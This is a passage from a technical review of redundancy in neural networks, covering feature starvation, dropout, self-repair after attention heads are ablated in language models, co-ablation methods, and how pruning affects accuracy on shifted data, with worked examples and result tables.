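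Weight decay may add to the effect. In a linear model it favors using a variety of features, because splitting a total weight of 1 equally among five equivalent features reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 0.2. But Zhang and Bottou note that weight decay on the inner layers of a deep network encourages sparse representations instead. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that stronger weight decay made the weight matrices of image, speech and language networks closer to low-rank, so that each matrix acted strongly in fewer directions. Doimo and colleagues needed weight decay to get copies. Together these results suggest that weight decay, a standard training setting, can increase the number of copies while reducing the variety of what they copy, although the two studies measured different things in different networks.

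Starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the strongest feature in the training data is also reliable after deployment, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting to them.

### Five predictors instead of one

Zhang and Bottou illustrate the risk with a model that has several features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on the training data, so training can reach zero error using only one. Suppose there are five features, and each is independently missing at test time with probability 0.2. A missing feature contributes zero to the score. A model that relies on one feature fails with probability 0.2, while a model that uses all five fails only when all five are missing, which has probability $0.2^5 = 0.00032$.

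The improvement by a factor of 625 requires the features to go missing independently. If they only go missing together, say because the camera lens is covered, the model with five features also fails with probability 0.2. Partial dependence also greatly reduces the improvement. Suppose a covered lens accounts for half of each feature's 0.2 chance of going missing. All five are then missing with probability just over 0.1, so the four extra features only halve the risk.

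None of this is visible on the training set, where both models make no errors. Both would also make no errors on held-out data of the same kind, so an engineer who deletes four of the five features will see no change in ordinary test accuracy.

### Dropout and missing features

Dropout makes such features useful during training. At each step it sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability $\delta$ and multiplies the others by $1/(1-\delta)$ to keep the average the same. In the steps where dropout switches off the stripes, the mane lowers the training error, which favors keeping it.

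Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, gave this intuition a precise form for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. They describe a game between a statistician, who chooses the weights $\theta$ to make the expected loss small, and an adversary who corrupts the data to make it large. The adversary multiplies each input feature by a random factor $\xi_j$. The factors must be independent of each other and of the data, lie between 0 and $1/(1-\delta)$, and average 1. They proved that

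$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x \odot \xi,\, y,\, \theta)\right] = \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{dropout}}\left[\ell(x \odot \xi,\, y,\, \theta)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $x \odot \xi$ is the corrupted input. In other words, the adversary's best choice is dropout noise. The proof uses the fact that the loss is a convex (upward-curving) function of the score. Spreading a factor out around its average then raises the expected loss, and the most spread-out choice puts all the probability on the two ends of the allowed range. It follows that the loss during dropout training is an upper limit on the expected loss under every corruption the adversary could have chosen.

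In a linear regression with five perfect predictors, each coded as +1 or −1, any five weights that sum to 1 minimize the ordinary least squares error, including a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. With dropout at any rate $\delta$ above zero, the formula that Blanchet and colleagues derive has only one solution, which gives all five features the same weight, $1/(5 + \delta/(1-\delta))$.

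The guarantee covers features that fade, vanish or become exaggerated independently of one another, but not a cause that removes several features at once. Because the factors cannot be negative, it also does not cover a feature that starts to predict the opposite answer. Blanchet and colleagues extend the result to dropout on the hidden neurons of networks with one hidden layer, but not to deep networks.

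In a neural network, moreover, dropout switches off neurons, and a feature may occupy many neurons. If 50 neurons carry the stripes, dropout at a rate of 50% will almost never remove the stripes altogether, so the mane is still unnecessary. This may be why dropout failed to correct starvation in the experiment with points in a plane. (Switching off a whole sensor during training avoids the problem, since no copy of its signal remains.)

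### Fine-tuning with 90% dropout

Very high dropout rates also remove most copies, but they make it hard for a network to learn anything from scratch. Zhang and Bottou avoided this by using such high rates only for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a smaller dataset. They started from networks trained on ImageNet and applied 90% dropout to the last hidden layer. These networks have shortcut connections that carry the results of earlier layers directly forward, so that hidden layer gives access to features from the whole network.

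They used four image collections, each divided into four sub-datasets with the same classes but different sources. PACS, for example, includes photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has photographs of wild animals. They fine-tuned on three sub-datasets and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each sub-dataset had been the test set. They chose the training settings using only images like those in the training set, so the method was not tuned to the shifted data. The ensembles in the comparison combine the predictions of several snapshots from one fine-tuning run.

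| Accuracy on the unseen sub-dataset (%) | Plain fine-tuning | Ensemble | 90% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50: VLCS | 78.3 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| ResNet50: Office Home | 71.4 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| ResNet50: PACS | 87.3 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| ResNet50: Terra Incognita | 51.0 | 52.3 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50: average | 72.0 | 72.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-L, a larger network: average | 70.5 | 70.5 | 71.4 |

The gains were modest but consistent for ResNet50, and the larger network gained nothing on Office Home. A more usual dropout rate of 50% gave much of the benefit, with ResNet50 averaging 73.3%.

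Two further experiments support the explanation that dropout uses existing features better instead of creating new ones. When Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet50 from scratch on VLCS, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% reduced accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. They also fine-tuned a second ResNet50, pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs but with fewer random alterations, such as erasing or mixing parts of the images. Using 90% dropout raised that network's average only from 70.0% to 70.6%, while plain fine-tuning of the network with more varied training reached 72.0%. The features a network already has therefore seem to matter at least as much as how fine-tuning uses them.

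The evidence is less direct about what the extra features are. The main comparison gives accuracy only on the shifted data, so part of the gain may reflect higher accuracy in general. Dropout also limits overfitting to a small dataset, and the accuracy figures don't show how much of the gain comes from this and how much from using more features. A direct test would be to hide particular cues and check whether the dropout-trained network still recognizes the object.

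### Later tests of the same idea

Another way to get more features is to train several networks from different random starting points and join their last layers. Zhang and Bottou had found earlier that this works surprisingly well, and Yunis confirmed it in image classification. Linear probes on the joined networks did much better on shifted data than probes on one larger network, even though the larger network had more parameters. Training from different starting points apparently provided some of the missing features that size alone did not.

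Yunis then tried to make the networks differ on purpose. In image classification, training them to have dissimilar representations worked substantially better than relying on random starting points, but constraining the training updates in successive rounds did not. In language models, Yunis found no version of training for dissimilar representations that beat random starting points on shifted text. Penalizing agreement between the networks' predictions did not help either, nor did giving extra weight to wrong predictions or to confident ones. This may be because predicting the next word in varied text already requires so many features that few remain to be added, but these experiments do not test that.

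*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) varied how strongly a network adapts its features to its training task. As adaptation to CIFAR-10 grew stronger, accuracy kept rising on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10C, a version with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. The accuracy of a linear probe for CIFAR-100, which has different classes, rose at first but fell drastically once adaptation became very strong. Specialization was therefore harmless or even helpful when the shift degraded the images but kept the same classes, though it hurt when the new task needed distinctions that the old one did not.

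### When extra features do harm

So far a failing feature has gone silent. A feature can also reverse, as a grassland background does when the zebras are in a zoo and the antelopes are on grassland. Suppose two cues each give the right answer 80% of the time, independently, both before and after a shift, and a coin toss settles disagreements. They are both right in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%, so accuracy is $0.64 + 0.16 = 80\%$. Now add a third independent cue with accuracy $q$ and take a majority vote. The third cue decides only the disagreements, so accuracy becomes $0.64 + 0.32q$:

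| Accuracy of the third cue after the shift | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 80% (unchanged) | 89.6% |
| 50% (uninformative) | 80.0% |
| 10% (mostly reversed) | 67.2% |

In this example, the third cue is worth keeping if it is right more than half the time after the shift. If its accuracy will either stay at 80% or drop to 10%, keeping it raises expected accuracy as long as the chance of the drop is below 43%. Someone who cares only about the worst case should remove the cue if there is any chance of that drop. People therefore disagree about extra features partly because they expect different shifts and differ in how much they worry about the worst one.

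Invariance methods try to identify the features that will reverse. Researchers collect training data from several environments, such as safari parks, zoos and farms, and train the network to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Grassland fails this test if some of the zebras live in zoos. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) does this by making the network sparser, channel by channel, so it removes features to improve robustness. The approach works only if the training environments differ in the feature that later reverses. If every zebra in the training photographs is wild, grassland predicts the label as reliably as stripes do.

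These methods have had mixed results in practice. Zhang and Bottou cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz on the same four collections of images, in which plain training matched and often beat purpose-built methods, including two well-known invariance methods. This is evidence against removing features on these datasets. But a change from photographs to sketches mostly removes color and texture and leaves shape just as informative, so it is a poor test of methods designed for features whose relationship to the label reverses.

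The information bottleneck gives a more general argument for removing features. On this view, a good representation $Z$ of an input $X$ keeps as much information as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about everything else. Training minimizes

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets the value of a bit about the label. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that the original training of a language model with 7 billion parameters roughly followed the two phases that the theory predicts. The model's representations first gained information about the output, and then lost information about the input.

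However, the bottleneck measures both $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Z;Y)$ on the training distribution. If the stripes already determine the label there, encoding the mane or the grassland increases $I(X;Z)$ without increasing $I(Z;Y)$. The objective therefore penalizes both, even though the mane is a useful spare feature and the grassland is a misleading one. It also offers no protection when the misleading feature is the strongest. In the experiment with brightened dogs and darkened cats, the most compressed representation that still predicts the label is brightness.

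That case shows that removal alone is not enough, because a network that has learned only brightness has no better feature to fall back on. It first needs more features, and then data from other conditions to determine which of them are reliable. Extra features are more likely to help when a shift will probably hide cues one at a time, or when engineers will have some shifted data to retrain the last layer. Removal is the better choice when there is evidence that a particular feature reverses. A feature's low usefulness on the training data is not evidence that it will reverse.

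### Changing the amount of overlap directly

These arguments concern which features overlap, but some theories treat redundancy as a single quantity with a best value. Bi and colleagues argue that networks generalize best at an intermediate level of redundancy, between losing useful structure to compression and having every unit do the same thing. They illustrate this with networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images. But their redundancy score does not distinguish duplicate features from different ones, so even a network at the ideal level might have the wrong kind of overlap.

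Ponnock directly changed one kind of overlap in the attention of small image networks, measured by how closely each image patch's row of attention weights resembled the average row. The networks in the main experiment, which had learned to copy the attention of an already trained network, scored 0.468. Ponnock then added a penalty on overlap at four strengths, with three training runs at each. The strongest penalty reduced the score to about 0.444, while accuracy on ordinary images and the sharpness of the attention stayed almost the same.

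Ponnock predicted that less overlap would make the networks more robust, but effective robustness showed no trend as the penalty increased. Measured in the ratio form and at matched in-distribution accuracy, it changed by an average of −0.3, +0.8, +0.2 and 0.0 points from the weakest penalty to the strongest. The 95% intervals around these averages ranged from ±2.6 to ±7.7 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the two-point gain from 90% dropout. Ponnock argues that a steady effect of about one point would have shown up as a trend across the four penalty strengths, though each average comes from only three runs.

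Comparisons between training methods showed no clear pattern either. Networks trained from scratch had the most overlap, with a score of 0.584, and were the least robust. When training followed Ponnock's stopping rule, the most robust networks were those that started with all the pretrained network's weights and continued training, but they had more overlap (0.513) than networks that only copied its attention.

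The experiment is weak evidence about duplicate neurons or weakly relevant features because the penalty acted on attention. Two patches can both attend to a zebra's neck while one detects the stripes and the other the mane, or they can attend to different parts of the animal and both detect stripes.

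## How networks compensate when internal parts are removed

Switching off part of a trained network leaves the remaining weights unchanged, but later components receive different inputs and so produce different outputs. These changes can offset much of the damage, an effect researchers call self-repair. They have studied it most closely in language models, using a task simple enough to trace through individual components.

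### Which name comes next

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", the next word should be "Mary". A language model scores every word in its vocabulary, then converts these scores, called logits, to probabilities. Mary's logit minus John's is the margin, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A margin of 4.3 logits makes "Mary" about 74 times as likely as "John".

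Each layer of these models contains several attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier words, and a block of ordinary neurons. Each component adds its output to a shared running total, from which the model computes the logits. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each component directly adds to the margin, apart from its influence on later components.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two groups of heads that matter for this task. Retrieval heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads, in later layers, respond to the growing signal for "Mary" by attending back to the name and lowering its logit. Ablating the retrieval heads leaves the copy-suppression heads with less signal to respond to, so they lower the logit less. Other components may also add more to it.

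*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the history of both effects. Wang and colleagues mapped this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model. When they ablated the main heads, "backup name mover" heads took over, and heads that had been working against the name had less effect. McGrath and colleagues then found compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and named it the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed part of self-repair to a rescaling step called normalization and part to neurons that normally erase some of the signal. They concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

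The compensation in GPT-2 small is large. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main heads that supply the name. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the three main heads hardly matter.

### Accounting for the damage

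Gupta and colleagues split the effect of damaging the retrieval heads into separate terms:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

- $D$, the deficit, is the direct contribution to the margin that the damaged heads lose.
- $R$ is released suppression, the amount by which the copy-suppression heads subtract less.
- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and neuron blocks.
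- $N$ is the effect of normalization, which rescales the running total just before the model computes its logits.
- $H$, the harm, is the fall in the margin at the output.

The sum $R + B + N$ is the total repair. Any of the three terms can be negative and add to the harm. The equation holds by construction, because $N$ is defined as whatever the direct contributions leave unexplained. It shows where compensation happens but does not explain why.

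In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression supplied 0.32 logits and the backup response 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The copy-suppression heads had been subtracting only 0.41 logits before the ablation, so most of their suppression had already been released. When Gupta and colleagues ablated 20 or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the released suppression.

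Compression can trigger the same compensation without deleting anything. Quantization stores weights at lower precision, and a 4-bit version allows each weight at most 16 values. Gupta and colleagues quantized ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54:

$$0.54 = 1.70 - (R + B + N), \quad \text{so} \quad R + B + N = 1.16$$

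The rest of the network made up for 68% of the loss, so a test of the output alone would have shown less than a third of the internal damage. Because the rounding was deliberately crude, these numbers illustrate compensation but do not estimate the damage well-tuned quantization would cause.

### Larger models repaired less

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Ablating ten heads damages some models more than others, so they compared the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits. The 410M model recovered the full deficit and ended about 0.05 logits above its original margin. In the 12B model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not recovered.

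A second experiment used new sentences and a deficit of about 0.8 logits, and it gives every term for each model:

| Pythia model | Deficit | Released suppression | Backup response | Normalization | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
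| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired the whole deficit, while the three larger ones left 54% to 68% of it unrepaired, which looks more like a step than a steady decline. The repair also worked differently among the smaller models. It came mainly from released suppression in the 410M model and mainly from the backup response in the 1B model.

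Released suppression is limited by how much suppression the intact model had. The copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and only 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot, favoring "Mary" too strongly in their middle layers and then correcting this with suppression, while larger models need less correction as they build up the answer. Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The overshoot also disappears when they compare the right name with the rest of the vocabulary instead of with "John".

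The larger models still have useful backups. In the 12B model, the surviving attention heads added a net 0.07 logits after the damage. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their original outputs, the harm grew by about 0.30 logits. Other heads may cancel much of the benefit by changing in the opposite direction, although the study did not test this.

Larger models also tended to repair less of the damage from quantization, but Pythia-410M, which recovered fully from ablation, recovered only partly here. With better-tuned rounding, and at deficits near 0.5 logits where the models reached them, the share of the deficit that became harm rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

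This evidence comes from one task, with sentences built from templates. Pythia and OPT are older model families, and the largest model tested has 12 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in today's much larger models. The study also uses only one trained model of each size, and its compression experiments left the copy-suppression heads undamaged. After losing 0.38 logits from its original margin of 4.32, the 12B model still answers correctly, with "Mary" about 50 times as likely as "John". In practice, an engineer who tests a compression method on a small model cannot assume that a larger one will tolerate the same internal damage.

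### Repair or standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is a fixed relation between components that is already at work in the intact model. The word "repair" suggests instead that a component detects a loss and compensates for it. Ablation cannot distinguish these explanations because it only compares the model with and without the signal, so they varied the signal's strength.

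They asked four language models whether short statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set the core's signal to a chosen level $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal value, at $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about which statement in the pair the model is reading, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict and fitted a line:

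$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the contribution that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the connection to it. A component with negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. For one neuron in the model Gemma-2-9B, the fit for true statements has $\mathrm{own}_r = -0.33$ and $\gamma_r = -0.73$:

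| Signal in the core | Neuron's contribution to the correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Normal ($\lambda = 1$) | −1.06 |
| Removed ($\lambda = 0$) | −0.33 |
| Reversed ($\lambda = -1$) | +0.40 |

Removing the signal raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73. An ablation study would count this as repair, but nothing has switched on to compensate. The neuron still pushes the network away from the correct verdict, only less strongly.

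Ahmad and colleagues found that the components' contributions changed gradually as the signal fell. If a component switched on in an emergency, its contribution should stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise. Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. The other 16 reinforced the core, so their contributions weakened along with it. Lines fitted at three signal levels explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at two levels in between, depending on the model.

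The data support a smooth response but not specifically a linear one, because joining the nearest measured points predicted the in-between levels better than the fitted line did. Outside the range from −1 to 1, the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general.

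They ran the same test on the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the main heads could influence followed the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the strongest connection, with a slope of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next strongest. Earlier researchers had labeled five of the seven as backups.

However, a counterweight need not oppose the right answer in the intact model. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is large enough, the total contribution is positive even though $\gamma_r$ is negative. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together already added 0.57 logits to the margin before the main heads were ablated. "Standing opposition" therefore describes copy suppression well, but the evidence suggests that backup heads have a standing connection and can contribute positively even before ablation.

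Self-repair can therefore be a side effect of how a network ordinarily regulates the strength of its signals, even if training never prepared it for the loss of its parts. The amount of "repair" also depends on how the experimenter ablates. Replacing an activation with zero, with its average or with its value on another input each sets the signal to a different level, and the level can vary from sentence to sentence. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced one of the main heads in GPT-2 small with its average, 40% of the sentence pairs fell outside the range where the line holds.

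### Why removing one part at a time misleads

Whatever causes it, compensation makes single ablations a poor measure of importance. Suppose two parts, A and B, produce an output worth 1:

| How the parts produce the output | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each part supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both parts are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |

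Ablating two parts one at a time and adding the losses gives the right total only when each part supplies half of the effect. If either part is enough on its own, removing just one causes no loss, so both look useless. If both parts are necessary, removing either one loses the whole effect, so the losses add up to twice the true total.

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups that single ablations miss. An experimenter first names a set $S$ of main components. The method measures how much the model's output changes when each other component $u$ is ablated, once with $S$ working and once with $S$ removed. The score is the difference:

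$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ working})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in output. If A is the main part and either part is enough, B's score is $1 - 0 = 1$, while an irrelevant part scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that in some networks no score based only on a component's activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

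In GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation found the eight known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941. This is the probability that the method ranks a random backup above a random non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the method's result depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

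The method requires knowing the main components in advance. The evidence for it is also weaker outside this well-studied case. The scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Small losses that add up to a large one

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found a much larger gap between single and joint ablation. Ye trained small transformers, each with 16 attention heads and four neuron blocks, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on longer lists. One group of components had large gradients, meaning the training error was sensitive to their weights, but seemed to matter little when ablated. Ablating these components one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them all together reduced it by 43.8 points.

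Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss from removing one component, not with the sum of the individual losses. Ye counted 35 attention heads of this kind across ten training runs. At three or four per run, the individual losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be roughly four times as large. The gap also varied widely between runs. In one run, the average single ablation slightly improved accuracy, while the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, the average single ablation reduced accuracy by 9 points and the joint ablation reduced it by 14.

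Large image networks show a similar pattern, although part of it has a less interesting cause. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed blocks from an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of layer, called Mamba. Removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Across three model sizes and both types of block, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

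Kousar and Zia then replaced each ablation with a change of the same size that scrambled which channels it affected. For single blocks, the scrambled changes did almost as much damage as the real ablations, so the damage mostly reflected how sensitive that part of the network was to any disturbance. For most pairs of neighboring blocks, scrambled changes that kept the two disturbances aligned also reproduced most of the extra joint damage. They did not for whole groups, such as all six attention blocks, where the real ablation caused a 20.6-point loss and the scrambled version caused a 7.8-point loss. A joint loss larger than the sum of the single losses therefore does not prove that one part was backing up another.

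Overlap between features can also make the effect of ablating them together smaller than the sum of their individual effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated related features in a model of gene activity and measured the effects on later features. Ablating two features together produced 0.74 times the sum of their individual effects, and ablating three produced 0.59 times the sum. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy because ablating the third feature adds little once the first two are gone. A true spare, however, would have little effect when ablated alone and a large effect once its partner was gone. The word "redundancy" therefore covers two patterns with opposite implications for ablation, and distinguishing them requires ablating the features together.

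### What this means for pruning

Many pruning methods score each component on its own and delete those with the lowest scores. If two components, A and B, do the same job and either is enough, both get a score of zero. The method may then delete both, even though each score was correct for the intact network. Recalculating the scores after each deletion would avoid this, because B becomes important once A is gone. The pruned network would then be as accurate as before, but it would have no backup for B, and measuring its accuracy would not reveal this loss of fault tolerance.

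Scores based on gradients take less compute to calculate and are wrong in different ways. In Ye's networks, the rank correlation between a component's gradient and its effect when ablated was 0.72 for reversing lists but only 0.27 for sorting them. Some heads in late layers had small gradients but were essential. Ablating two such components lowered accuracy on reversal by an average of 36 points, so a method that deletes the components with the smallest gradients would probably delete essential ones. Ye measured these losses on lists longer than the training lists, so they are relevant to distribution shift, but they do not show whether accuracy would have fallen less on lists of ordinary length.

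Pruning can also remove the components that would have compensated, so a network's tolerance of losing a few attention heads is a poor guide to how it will handle losing half of them. Gupta and colleagues deleted half of the heads in each Pythia model, sparing the copy-suppression heads. The surviving parts still offset some of the loss when the deleted set included many of the top retrieval heads, though less in larger models. For typical random sets, the average compensation was close to zero and sometimes negative.

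### Do backups help with unusual inputs?

A network that copes with missing parts might also cope with unusual data, since both can weaken an internal signal. The standing connections that Ahmad and colleagues describe operate on every input, so if an odd phrasing weakened the retrieval of "Mary", copy suppression should weaken too and reduce the effect. This is a prediction, because their experiments changed internal signals and did not test shifted text. Compensation would not help if a typing error turned "Mary" into another word, as the main heads and their backups would all receive the same wrong word.

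Kousar and Zia ran a short test with 10,000 images and four kinds of corruption. On clean images, ablating the early Mamba blocks did about the same damage as a scrambled change. On images with random noise, ablating three of these blocks did up to 4.1 points more damage than a scrambled change, so their specific contents had become useful. A component that looks unimportant on clean images can therefore matter on noisy ones. But with blur or heavy image compression, scrambled changes mostly did more damage than ablations.

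Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied language models' ability to recover from damaged inputs, which they treat as related to self-repair but distinct from it. They trained small transformers on clean number sequences, and the models often gave the right answer even when some numbers in the test sequences were corrupted. Ablating half or even all of the heads in any one layer left this ability largely intact on average, so it did not depend on a particular group of backup heads within a layer. Further training on moderately corrupted sequences had a much larger effect. It raised the corruption level at which accuracy fell to 50%, from 40% of the numbers to 90%, with no measurable loss on clean sequences.

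*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of redundant internal parts and training. Kurosawa built a network to detect events such as small earthquakes and machine faults from eight sensor channels. After a shared first stage, the network has eight parallel arms and three output heads, and it averages the results within each group. During training, Kurosawa blanked each channel with a probability of 20%, a method called sensor dropout, and switched off random arms and output heads. Removing internal parts from the trained network barely affected its performance on clean data, where its AUC stayed at or above 0.997.

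Kurosawa then added noise and changed one ingredient at a time. The AUC here is the probability that the detector scores a random event above a random stretch without one:

| Detector | Noise as strong as the signal | Noise about three times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Only one arm and one output head switched on | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Full network trained without sensor dropout | 0.81 | 0.60 |
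| Simple convolutional network with sensor dropout | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Small transformer with sensor dropout | 0.89 | 0.70 |

In the heavier noise, switching off the redundant arms reduced performance by 0.05, while training without sensor dropout reduced it by 0.30. The small benefit of the redundant arms fits the earlier calculation for noisy copies, since all eight arms receive the output of the same first stage and probably share many of its errors. Sensor dropout acts on the inputs and forces the network to use evidence from different channels.

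Kurosawa switched off the arms only after training, as pruning does, so the experiment doesn't show how a network trained with a single arm would perform. Sensor dropout alone also didn't protect against heavy noise. The simple convolutional network used the same sensor dropout and coped slightly better than the full network when four of the eight sensors failed, but it did little better than guessing in heavy noise. Kurosawa suggests that the full network's more flexible first stage helps it benefit from sensor dropout, but did not test that stage separately.

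## How pruned networks perform on shifted data

Engineers who prune a network usually retrain it afterwards, unlike researchers running ablation experiments. Retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for some of the deleted ones, and it often restores accuracy on data like the training data. Studies have found mixed results on whether it also restores accuracy on shifted data.

### The pruning procedure

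Most studies use some version of these steps:

1. Train the full network.
2. Give each weight a score that estimates its importance.
3. Set the lowest-scoring weights to zero permanently.
4. Retrain the remaining weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough or its ordinary test accuracy starts to fall.

The simplest pruning score is a weight's absolute value. Another multiplies the weight by the activation it acts on, measured on a small batch of examples, so a large weight scores low if its input neuron is rarely active. Structured pruning scores whole units instead. In image networks these are often filters, small pattern detectors applied at every position in the image. None of these scores measures whether a weight would be useful on other data. If each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, 13 rounds leave $0.8^{13} \approx 5.5\%$ of the original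 weights.

Researchers then test the pruned network on shifted data. For images, they often use CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Other tests use new photographs or artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects. For text, researchers write sentences where a common shortcut gives the wrong answer.

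### Less room for pruning on harder images

The early evidence comes from image classifiers. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured how much of a network they could remove before its error rose by more than half a percentage point. They called this share the network's prune potential:

$$P(D) = \max\{\, r : \mathrm{err}_D(\text{share } r \text{ removed}) - \mathrm{err}_D(\text{original}) \le 0.5 \text{ points} \,\}$$

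Here $D$ is the test data, so the same network can have a high prune potential on ordinary images and a low one on corrupted images. The corrupted images had medium severity, and the last column averages over the kinds of corruption:

| Network and training data | Parts removed | Prune potential, ordinary images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 84.9% | 66.7% |
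| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Weights | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

Removing 84% of ResNet20's weights barely changes its accuracy on ordinary test images, but exceeds its average prune potential on corrupted images. For some kinds of noise, its prune potential was close to zero, so even light pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point. The wide network WRN16-8 could be pruned almost as much on corrupted images as on ordinary ones. The difference was also small when filters were pruned from ResNet18, but only because few could be removed even for ordinary images.

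Prune potential can exaggerate a small loss because it treats a loss of 0.6 points the same as a loss of 20. Liebenwein and colleagues therefore also compared how much each network's error rose from ordinary to corrupted images. In ResNet20, this rise was up to about 2 points larger after weight pruning and 3 points larger after filter pruning. This modest difference grew as they pruned more.

They also found that pruned networks made decisions in much the same way as the original. When images were blanked except for the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the original network, the pruned networks still classified them confidently, while a separately trained network did not. This is consistent with pruning mostly removing duplicate features, which would leave the same features in place but reduce the averaging that protects them from noise. It isn't proof, because nobody identified which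 features the deleted weights carried.

### Language models that lean more on shortcuts

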